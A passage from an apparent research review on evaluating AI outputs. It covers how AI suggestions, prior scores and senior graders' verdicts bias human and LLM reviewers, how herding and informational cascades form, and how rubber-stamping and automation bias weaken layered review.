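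For example, suppose a model applies a theme to 40 quotes, and people who haven't seen its labels also apply the theme to 40, but only 20 quotes are on both lists. F1 is (2 × 20) / (40 + 40), or 0.5. Other people then label the same quotes with the model's suggestions in view, and follow the model on 60% of the quotes where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. They add the theme to 12 of the 20 quotes that only the model had labelled, and drop it from 12 of the 20 that only people had labelled. Both lists still have 40 quotes, but they now share 32, so F1 rises to (2 × 32) / (40 + 40), or 0.8.

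In general, if the model and the people use a label about equally often and reviewers follow the model on a share *f* of the disagreements,

assisted F1 = blind F1 + *f* × (1 − blind F1).

GPT-4's rise from 0.47 to 0.79 implies an *f* of about 0.6, and Llama's rise implies slightly more. These estimates are rough because the model probably used some labels much more often than people did.

The model's score of 0.47 against the blind labels may not reflect its real quality, because those labels are a doubtful standard. Agreement among the crowdworkers was low to medium, and someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one that fits, so some of the model's suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the blind majority, which could mean that both noticed something people overlooked or that both misread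 the themes in the same way. The experiment has no independent standard to decide between these explanations. The assisted score of 0.79 still can't serve as a test of the model, because a persuasive model would get a high score whether or not it was right.

Both models are now old. A stronger model would presumably make better suggestions, so following it would do less harm to the labels. But the formula does not include the model's accuracy, so the inflation would remain as long as reviewers followed the model in some cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, which leaves open whether experts would follow the model less often.

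### Professional translators and search assessors

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested AI-assisted grading with 21 professional translators. They graded English-to-German translations, nearly all of which were produced by machines. A GPT-4-based system first highlighted possible errors. The translators corrected the highlighting, then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100 without a suggested score.

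| | Unassisted | With the model's highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two translators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Seconds per passage | 58 | 52 |

Zouhar and colleagues argue that automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's suggestions, does not explain the greater consistency of the final scores, because the translators gave those scores themselves. This argument seems too generous, because a model can influence a score without proposing one. The scores were five points lower on average, probably because the highlighting drew attention to faults, as the researchers suggest.

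The higher correlation needs care because both translators saw the same model's highlighting. In the blending model, the scores of two checkers who each give half the weight to a first grader's score correlate at 0.67 if they see different first graders' work. The correlation rises to 0.83 if they see the same grader's work, because they then share that grader's errors as well as the true scores. Adding more reviewers wouldn't remove those errors from the average. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research consistent with this, which found that errors followed more of a pattern in labels that started with a machine and were more random in labels from people working alone.

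Still, there is some evidence that the translators' grades improved. The assisted scores for individual passages matched an earlier, separate set of human grades better than the unassisted scores did, and the shared highlighting can't explain the closer match.

The researchers also corrupted some translations with nonsense words and left the nonsense unhighlighted. Translators marked it in 71% of cases with the model's help and 56% without. However, they scored the corrupted version lower than the original in only 76% of cases with help, compared with 86% without. They kept 84% of the model's highlighted errors on the passage before a corrupted one and 73% on the passage after, apparently because they noticed that the model had missed something and became more careful. The heavy editing of automatic marks in the study by Riley and colleagues also showed that professionals don't accept everything.

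Zouhar and colleagues warn against using their method to evaluate automatic metrics, for the same reason that GPT-4's F1 score rose in the crowdworker experiment. Their results may also show another bias, since both the highlighting system and the assisted translators ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. That system may have been the best, but a team comparing chatbots should be wary of letting one of them, or a closely related model, propose the grades.

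*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) is another test with trained graders. Assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, judged whether passages answered a search query, and the researchers compared three ways of using a language model's labels. The model often rated a passage as more relevant than the assessors did, partly because it drew inferences a person would consider unwarranted. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), having people edit the model's suggested labels brought no obvious benefit over using the model alone. If that holds elsewhere, a team may be paying for human review that barely changes its conclusions about which system is better.

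These expert studies used models that are now well behind the best. An experiment with expert graders, a current model and a blind control group would be far more useful to a team setting up this kind of review today.

### Which mistakes reviewers catch

Beck and colleagues studied what makes a reviewer notice that a suggestion is wrong. They had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen stated a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

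Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which were wrong. Someone who called every figure wrong would have been right 57% of the time, and participants were right only about 67% of the time. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Wrong grades for AI outputs may often be of this last kind, because a reviewer can't tell that a 4 out of 5 is wrong without applying the rubric to the answer.

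Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so *c* and *s* from the first section both fell. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. In a queue where most grades are right, a lower *s* prevents many needless changes, so total accuracy might well improve. But a team looking for a few dangerous answers would let more of them through.

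A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This suggests that a good start doesn't make reviewers complacent, although three figures may be too few to do so. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. However, fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and sceptics may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

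Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one. Imperfect review can still be worthwhile if the alternative is expensive. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that for emissions data of this kind, having non-experts check a model's labels substantially reduced the need for specialists.

### When the reviewer is also a model

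Teams also use LLM judges for the second review. One model may draft an answer, a judge score it, and the same or another judge score the revision with the earlier score still in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how the earlier score affects the later one.

Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

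| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, and only the change for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to the choice of texts. Scores from the two strongest commercial models changed the most, but within the Llama family, the smallest model's scores changed much more than those of the other two. Newer models have since replaced all eight, and the table gives little basis for predicting how they would behave.

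This may not be anchoring in the sense used for human checkers. If a judge blended the old score with its own, an old score of 3.9 would lower the new one much less than an old score of 1.0. GPT-4.1 did roughly this when it graded one of the summaries. Each extra point on the old score raised the new one by 0.27, and the average drop also implies that the old score had a weight of about a quarter. But on a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history and 4.36 with an old score, and the value of the old score hardly mattered. That looks more like a response to being told of an earlier rejection. The label "revision" on its own lowered the score to 4.80. The prompt with the old score also contained the attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score. It also didn't include high old scores, which might have made the judges too generous.

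The same researchers ran a second test with known answers. A company's classifier had sorted 441 items from a messaging system into three categories, from compliant to prohibited, and had got 222 wrong according to human labels. GPT-4.1 re-graded those 222. It corrected 48 (21.6%) when it could not see the classifier's label and 25 (11.3%) when it could. For the 219 items the classifier had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

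Showing GPT-4.1 the label clearly did harm here, but hiding it would not have made the model a useful checker. Without the label, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 of the first group and 167 of the second, or 215 out of 441, while the original classifier had been right on 219.

A correct score, by contrast, can improve accuracy. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, gave three open-weight models the score that human specialists had agreed on for each of 98 health research papers, on a scale from 1 to 4. The models' own scores became more accurate in every setting. For the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, the share that matched the specialists' scores rose from 64% to 84%.

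When Preiss and Yang supplied each possible score in turn, the models' final score matched it 31.9% of the time, compared with 25% if they had ignored it. The effect was modest on this measure, but the written reviews changed as well. When the supplied score led a model to raise a score that had been too low, its review usually focused more on strengths and less on weaknesses. A person who checks such a grade against its justification, as the checkers in the consulting project did, would find that the two agree and learn little about whether the grade is right.

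### Remedies, tested and untested

The obvious way to keep old scores from influencing an LLM judge is to leave them out of its prompt. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that a model's grading history biased its later grades of student reports, and it similarly recommends grading each report in a separate session. This is easy, since a judge can start afresh each time, unlike a human checker who has already seen the evaluator's grade.

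If the old score has to stay visible, an instruction to ignore it is unreliable. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested such an instruction on GPT-4.1. For a summary graded from 0 to 5, the old score lowered the new one by 0.46 with the instruction and 0.43 without it. The instruction worked much better on items that the company's classifier had got right, where accuracy was 74% whether or not a wrong label was visible. But the visible label still reduced corrections from 30% to 23% on items the classifier had got wrong. Asking the model to reason through each criterion before scoring increased the drop on the summary to 0.63.

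*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The tool, which is already in use, shows human reviewers an LLM judge's proposed label and highlights the claims it relates to in the chatbot's answer. To discourage automatic acceptance, it makes reviewers pick a label from the rubric themselves instead of approving or rejecting the judge's choice.

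Nobody has tested whether this works in Kaleidoscope. The pilot had eight users and about 40 human-reviewed outputs, and was meant to find out whether the tool suited their work. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues provides some evidence, because two of its groups saw suggestions as text and had to select every label themselves. These groups were unanimous less often than the group with highlighted labels, but they still chose most of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. Making reviewers select labels themselves probably reduces the influence of the suggestions without removing it.

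This matters more in Kaleidoscope because the human labels decide which judges the tool may use. It creates three candidate judges for each rubric and keeps those whose macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, is above 0.5 against the human labels. With two equally common labels, a judge that picked labels at random would score about 0.5 against blind reviewers. If reviewers saw its labels and followed them on 60% of disagreements, it would score about 0.8, well above the threshold. Tan and colleagues describe the threshold as a local quality check and no guarantee of correctness, but it is a poor check if reviewers have seen the labels of a judge it is meant to test. Taking a majority vote of the remaining judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, since LLM judges often make the same mistakes. The test would be sounder if reviewers graded a sample blind,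 or gave their own grade before seeing the suggested one.

The best-tested remedy is to show reviewers the model's evidence but hide its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. A model searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, and crowdworkers did the same. The model agreed with labels from high-quality human raters 87.7% of the time, and the crowdworkers' majority vote agreed with them 80.6% of the time.

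People were still more accurate than the model on the sentences where its answers varied most. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. But nobody then reviews the other 1,638 sentences, where the model was more confident, and these figures imply that about 125 of them had a wrong label.

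Jain and colleagues then tried ten forms of assistance on the hard sentences. When people saw the model's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The exam experiments did not measure the effect of comments separately, but here the model's reasoning contributed to the over-reliance, so hiding a proposed grade while showing the argument for it may not make reviewers much more independent. As the crowdworkers became better at the task, the search results and quotations alone stopped helping them, and some of the forms that included the model's judgement made them less accurate.

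## Deference to earlier and senior graders

Suppose a checker reads a chatbot's answer, decides it should fail, and confirms the evaluator's pass anyway because the evaluator has more experience. This is deference and not anchoring, because the checker's own opinion hasn't changed. The psychologist Solomon Asch found an extreme form in 1951. People in his experiment sometimes agreed with a group's strikingly wrong judgement even though they clearly understood it was wrong (recounted in Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020, *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*).

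A checker who wants only to be right should sometimes defer to a colleague's grade. Two economics papers from 1992 show why this is reasonable and how it can waste the opinions of every later checker.

### Why sensible people give way

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip, so they go to A because the initial odds slightly favour it. They would have gone to A with either tip, so their choice gives the third person no new information. The third person therefore reasons in the same way, as does everyone after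 them. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined tips strongly favour B.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, in which a person's action no longer depends on their own information. In an example close to grading, a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it, since no referee can judge quality perfectly. After two rejections, a third referee should lean further towards rejection. A good paper may therefore never be published, even though each referee is being sensible.

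Suppose an evaluator grades each answer pass or fail, and a checker then reviews the grade. Half of all answers deserve to pass, each grader judges correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the checker has a 50% chance of being right whichever grade they record. Over the whole queue, the checker's grades will be 70% accurate whether they always defer to the evaluator or never do.

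The approver, however, is much better off if the checker never gives way. The evaluator's and checker's grades then match on 58% of answers (0.7² + 0.3²), and 84% of the matching grades are right. If the approver disagrees with a matching pair, the odds are (7/3)² × 3/7, or 7 to 3, that the pair is right, so the approver should follow it. If the evaluator and checker disagree, their grades cancel out and the approver should follow their own opinion. The final decision is then the same as a majority vote of three. The evaluator and checker are both right on 49% of answers and disagree on 42%, so the probability that the final decision is right is

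0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.784.

If the checker always defers to the first grader, the second grade is just a copy of the first. When the approver disagrees with the pair, each side is equally likely to be right, so the final decision is 70% accurate whether the approver follows the pair or ignores it. This is no better than one person's grade, even though three people have read every answer.

Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality. Deferring harms only the people who come after the checker, so the checker has no selfish reason to stop. Banerjee finds that a group may do better if some members have to decide without seeing anyone else's choice.

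Lengthening the chain barely helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. If each person is right with probability *p*, the chance that a very long chain settles on the right answer is

*p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

At 70% accuracy this is about 75%. A majority vote of just eleven independent graders would be right 92% of the time.

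When most answers deserve to pass, a checker who disagrees with the evaluator's pass does better to confirm it than to fail the answer. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 answers deserve to pass. If the evaluator passes an answer and the checker would have failed it, their opinions cancel out, leaving the starting odds of 3 to 2 that the answer is good. The approver knows the checker would have confirmed the pass either way, so the confirmation adds no information and the approver should confirm the pass too. The evaluator wrongly passes about 120 of the 400 bad answers, and nobody later in the chain fails any of them.

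The chain also passes about 25 bad answers that the evaluator had correctly failed, which brings the total number of bad answers passed to 145. A majority vote of three blind graders would pass only about 86. The chain rejects fewer good answers, about 92 compared with 130, but that is a poor trade-off for a team mainly worried about dangerous answers. The example assumes that everyone reads every answer and tries only to be right.

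### What people do in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997. They chose one of two urns at random. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A were of one kind, and two-thirds in urn B were of the other. Participants took turns drawing a ball and announcing which urn they thought was in use, and they earned money for a correct guess. Everyone heard the earlier guesses but saw only their own ball. If the first two people guess A, a third person who draws a ball that favours B should still guess A, because the odds are 2 to 1 that A is right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where early guesses gave later participants such a reason to disregard their own draw, and some cascades settled on the wrong urn.

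Still, people defer less than the theory recommends. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 such experiments. When following others would have paid better, most players stuck with their own information. The average player followed others only when the odds that their own information was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. The exact threshold depends on how one estimates the odds.

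This stubbornness would suit a grading team. In the three-grader example, a checker who disagrees with the evaluator has even odds of being right and would keep their own view. When an approver disagrees with an evaluator and checker who agree, the odds are 7 to 3 that the pair is right. That is just above the threshold, so the approver would give way. When graders behave this way, the final decision is 78.4% accurate.

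But the players in these experiments had no rank and earned money for being right. A checker may have to keep working with the evaluator, and may benefit more from agreeing than from being right. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the basic experiment, added a version that rewarded people for making reports that matched those of others, and observed substantial cascades. A team creates a similar incentive if it judges its checkers by how often the approver agrees with them.

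### Following the better grader

When graders differ in skill, it makes sense to follow the better one. Suppose the evaluator is right 80% of the time and the checker and approver 70%. A checker who disagrees with the evaluator should defer, since the odds are 12 to 7 that the evaluator is right. The approver then learns nothing from the checker and should also defer, so the final decision is 80% accurate. If the most skilled person goes last instead, and the checker keeps their own view, the best final decision is again a majority vote, which is right 82.6% of the time. This order does slightly better because the two weaker graders give their own views before they see the strongest grader's.

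Following the best grader also requires knowing who that is. Iselin (1987), in *Individual Versus Group Performance in Financial Decision Making*, tested this by asking 360 people with administrative experience in business or government to predict from financial data whether Australian land developers would fail within a year. Everyone first judged ten companies alone. A third of the participants then judged six of the companies again alone, while the rest did so in groups of three. Each group had one strong forecaster and two weak ones, three strong ones, or three weak ones.

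Iselin found that the mixed groups improved no more than the others, though they should have improved the most if the weak forecasters had recognised the strong one and followed them. After allowing for their earlier scores, the groups did about as well as majority votes among people who had worked alone. The test was not very sensitive, though, because participants counted as strong or weak based on only ten yes-or-no predictions. Someone with a 70% chance of getting each one right would score from five to nine about 92% of the time, so some of the strong forecasters had probably been lucky.

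Auditing is a closer parallel to layered grading, because managers review their staff's work before a partner signs it off. Trotman and Yetton studied what this review adds in *The Effect of the Review Process on Auditor Judgments* (1985). According to Iselin, they found no significant difference in performance between people who conferred and a simple average of separate judgements. Another 1985 study found that groups did better than averages on an audit review task, but its participants had already done the task alone, and Iselin argues that practice could explain the improvement. Other accounting studies cited by Iselin had mixed results. If conferring does no better than averaging, most of the benefit of a second person comes from reducing random error, and deference reduces that benefit.

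### Reputation

A reviewer who knows who did the work may also be judging the person. Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, studied real teams of audit managers and seniors, who rank below managers. The firms had classified each manager and senior as outstanding or average. Each manager graded memos by one outstanding and one average senior from their own team, first with the names on the memos and later without them.

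Average managers gave the outstanding seniors' memos better grades than the average seniors' memos only when the names were visible. Outstanding managers didn't appear to be affected by the names. The named versions always came first, and some managers may have recognised the memos the second time, which would have made the effect of removing the names look smaller than it was.

Reputation can be useful evidence. If the outstanding seniors' memos were better in ways that average managers couldn't see, knowing the names may have made the managers' grades more accurate. But in a review chain, the same reputation can be counted more than once. If a checker confirms a doubtful grade because the evaluator is well regarded, an approver who trusts both the evaluator's name and the checker's confirmation counts that reputation twice.

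Other research suggests that this kind of influence is common. *Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence* (2015) found that highly experienced audit managers and partners judged differently depending on how competent they believed the subordinate to be. *A comparison of auditor and non-auditor performance evaluations* found reputation bias among public accountants and other professionals, with no difference between the two groups. Graders of AI outputs are therefore probably susceptible too, although none of these experiments involved AI outputs.

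Even a colleague's personal feelings can affect a review. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an experiment with 119 managers and senior managers from two of the Big Four accounting firms, with nine years' experience on average. All received the same background information about a client, but some read that the auditor who prepared the work had found the client's financial controller extremely pleasant, while others read that the auditor had found the controller arrogant and condescending. Their recommendations differed depending on which description they had read. A comment such as "this chatbot is usually careless" might affect a checker in the same way, even if it is irrelevant to the answer being checked.

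A later stage can also influence an earlier one. *The Effects of a Supervisor's Active Intervention in Subordinates' Judgments* (2010) cites earlier research in which an audit supervisor's active intervention distorted a subordinate's judgement. An evaluator who knows that the approver dislikes low grades may give a 3 instead of a 2 before anyone has reviewed the answer. Hiding that grade from the approver wouldn't make the two grades independent, because the approver's preference affects both.

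### Who speaks first in a discussion

Stelmakh and colleagues looked for herding at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning by testing whether the first reviewer to speak in a discussion had a disproportionate influence on a paper's fate. They selected 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had divided their reviewers. For 755 papers, they asked the reviewer who had given the highest initial score to open the discussion and later asked the one who had given the lowest to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. The reviewers didn't know they were in an experiment.

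The requests strongly affected who spoke first. On a six-point scale, the openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If reviewers had followed the opener, the first group would be expected to have the higher acceptance rate.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points lower in the first group to 1 point higher, so any herding towards the opener is probably small. Not everyone did as asked, which weakened the test a little. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second, so the experiment changed who opened for about 44% of the papers. A rough correction for this raises the upper limit from 1 point to about 2, which is still small.

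Reviewers did influence one another, however. The spread of scores on a typical paper shrank by about a fifth. Reviewers who spoke first moved their scores towards the average of the initial scores, but other reviewers' changes offset this, and the order of speaking made no clear difference to the result.

Unlike a checker in sighted review, these reviewers had already submitted their own scores. They could also read one another's reviews during the discussion, so the opening message may have contained little new information. The trial had no group that skipped the initial scores, so we can't tell whether scoring first is what protected the reviewers from herding. The trial is also weak evidence about the effect of rank, because Stelmakh and colleagues chose the reviewers who opened the discussions for their opinions, not their seniority.

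Stelmakh and colleagues describe older experiments that did find an effect. In a 1987 experiment, the first solution proposed to a group predicted its decision better than the members' private opinions did. But the first speakers had volunteered and may have been more assertive or energetic than the rest. In a 1992 experiment, first speakers chosen at random had much less influence than volunteers. The groups knew the choice was random, though, and may have taken those speakers less seriously.

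Agreement after a discussion can also be misleading. In a 2000 study of hospital care, also described by Stelmakh and colleagues, discussion made paired reviewers agree more with each other, but no more with reviewers in other pairs. If the discussions had led reviewers to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too. Agreement between pairs did rise in the Google translation study, perhaps because those translators reread the text.

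### What a sign-off reveals

A recorded confirmation doesn't show whether the checker agreed with the earlier grade or deferred to it. The table again uses the three graders who are each right 70% of the time, on a queue where half the answers deserve to pass. It shows the effect of the checker deferring more often, assuming the approver knows the checker's habits and makes the best use of both grades.

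| Disagreements in which the checker gives way | Grades confirmed | Confirmations in which the checker really agreed | Confirmed grades that are right | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 84% | 78.4% |
| Half | 79% | 73% | 75% | 74.2% |
| All | 100% | 58% | 70% | 70.0% |

A manager who saw only the confirmation rate would probably prefer the bottom row, which has the least accurate final decisions. An overturn is more informative than a confirmation in this model, because a checker changes a grade only if they disagree with it.

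As with the exam marks, comparing blind and sighted grading shows how much disagreement is missing from the record. With 58% agreement in blind grading and 79% confirmation in sighted review, disagreement falls from 42% to 21%, half the expected rate. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is deference, anchoring or approval without close reading.

In laboratory experiments, too, a row of identical guesses may have different causes. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, addressed this by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their decisions. In a cascade, people would make the same choice whatever their own information was. People in a herd also all make the same choice, but some might have chosen differently if they had had different information.

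Sometimes the instructions make a confirmation ambiguous. Under the consulting project's "defensible" rule, a confirmed 2 could mean that the checker also thought the report deserved a 2, or that they would have given it a 3 but found the 2 defensible. An approver who counts the confirmation as a second vote for 2 is assuming more agreement than it shows.

This matters most when the approver is the best grader in the chain. Suppose the approver is right 80% of the time and the other two are right 70% of the time. The evaluator has passed an answer, the checker has confirmed the pass, and the approver thinks the answer should fail. If the checker always records their own opinion, there is a 58% chance that the pass is right, and the approver should sign it off. If the checker always gives way to the evaluator, the record is the same, but the chance is only 37% and the approver should overturn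 the pass.

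## Rubber-stamping and the errors that later checks miss

Rubber-stamping is approving a grade without forming an opinion of it or examining the output closely enough to find an error. Anchored and deferring checkers read the output, but a rubber-stamper would approve almost any grade that looked normal.

The definition of rubber-stamping depends on what the reviewer did, so a high approval rate doesn't show it. If 980 of 1,000 grades are right, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. A reviewer who opens none of the answers and overturns 20 grades at random also approves 98%, but on average finds fewer than one of the 20 wrong grades.

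Better evidence comes from how long reviewers spend on each answer, which sources they open, and how many errors they find compared with people who grade the same answers alone. However, a fast reviewer may be an expert, and anyone can open a source without reading it. The comparison with people working alone is the most informative, but it requires knowing which grades are wrong. The Google researchers knew this because they had planted false marks in the translations.

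### Why reviewers stop looking

The most obvious cause of rubber-stamping is time pressure. A checker with 200 answers to review in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each, and looking up one citation could take that long. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review of how nurses check each other's preparation of medicines, lists high workloads, frequent interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers to double-checking.

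People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of breast screening, where only three to five women in every thousand have cancer. A checker who has found nothing wrong in the last 300 answers will expect nothing wrong in the next one, and a longer deadline wouldn't change that expectation.

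Reviewers may also check less carefully because they expect another stage to catch errors. People tend to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which is called social loafing. In experiments, they pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly when others are doing it too. In a review chain, the evaluator may rely on the checker to catch mistakes, while the approver may assume the checker has already caught them.

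Finally, overturning a grade often takes work and brings no reward. In the consulting project, confirming a grade took no work, but changing one required a written justification. If nobody finds out whether a confirmation was right, a reviewer can approve without reading and face no consequences. Paying reviewers for each overturn would be a poor solution, since they could earn the money by changing grades that were right.

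These causes are hard to separate in practice. A good evaluator makes few errors and also earns the checker's trust, so a checker who stops looking for errors may be doing so because errors are rare or because they trust the evaluator.

### Two people watching one machine

Several experiments have tested whether adding a second person improves supervision of an automated system, which is roughly what reviewers do when an LLM judge proposes the grades. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two of these experiments, both using simulated flights.

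In the first, 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, even though they knew that the gauges were always accurate and could see that the gauges disagreed with the aid. They estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they didn't trust it blindly. Still, the aid raised correct responses overall, from 84 to 89 out of 100.

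The second experiment, which also appeared in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews. The second person made no significant difference. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.9 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions. Telling people they must verify every instruction didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. People who had the two kinds of error explained to them in advance followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but the explanation didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

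The crews differed somewhat from a checker and an approver, because the pilot made all the responses and the co-pilot solved multiplication problems while helping to monitor. Skitka also recorded errors but not how often each person looked at the gauges, so the co-pilots might have been loafing or just busy.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured how often people checked an automated system's diagnoses. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, supervised a simulated chemical plant in which the system made 144 diagnoses. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two readings. People working alone fully verified 112 diagnoses on average, while people who believed that the person beside them shared the task fully verified 85. Over the 48 minutes, the number verified rose slightly for people working alone and fell slightly for those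 with a partner.

When the researchers combined each pair's results, at least one partner had fully verified 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the 112 that one person verified alone. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest real gain, but 13 extra diagnoses is a small benefit for the added time of a second person.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a later study by Cymek, tested one way to prevent this. Some participants with a partner expected only the team's result to count, while others expected feedback on their own performance. The first group found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, so two of them together found more failures than one person. Both groups had partners,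 so a partner's presence alone can't explain the loss of effort, which seems to depend on whether anyone will find out what each person did.

On difficult material, two reviewers who each make 25% less effort can still find more failures than one reviewer making full effort. If a reviewer working alone would find half of the failures, the loss of effort reduces this to 37.5%. Two such reviewers whose misses are unrelated would together find 1 − 0.625², or 61%. The gain disappears completely only if one reviewer alone would find about 89% of the failures, or if the two tend to miss the same ones.

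### Searching after someone else

In a review chain, the second person often sees what the first one did. Cymek's 2024 study tested this with simulated mammograms in which participants searched for the letter E among Fs and visual noise. The images were blurred except in a small area around the mouse pointer, so the software could record how much of each image a participant uncovered. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E, and a coloured frame encouraged participants to spend no more than about nine seconds on each.

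In the first experiment, believing that someone else would search the same images didn't make participants careless. Cymek made participants believe that their computer communicated with a partner's, but the partners worked separately, could not see each other's marks, and had their results combined afterwards. They searched for about as long as people working alone. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, compared with the 64% or so expected from two unconnected people with the solo success rate.

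In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a colleague. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but the supposed colleague missed all nine targets in the last 80. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, who knew someone would see their work. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either group.

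The second inspectors found, on average, only 3.1 of the nine targets that their colleague had missed. People working alone found barely more (3.2), so the low figure reflects how hard the targets were to find rather than rubber-stamping. Pairs again found about two-thirds of all the targets between them, so in this task, letting the second person see the first one's marks did little harm.

Other experiments Cymek describes had worse results. In a simulated chemical plant, people who saw the results of a highly reliable colleague checked much less and found fewer defects. They were also doing two other tasks, and Cymek suggests that the heavier workload encouraged them to check less, though the experiments differed in other ways too. In a study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader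 was less reliable.

Reviewers can also put in less effort in ways that activity logs don't record. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others worked after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five in the last 80. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

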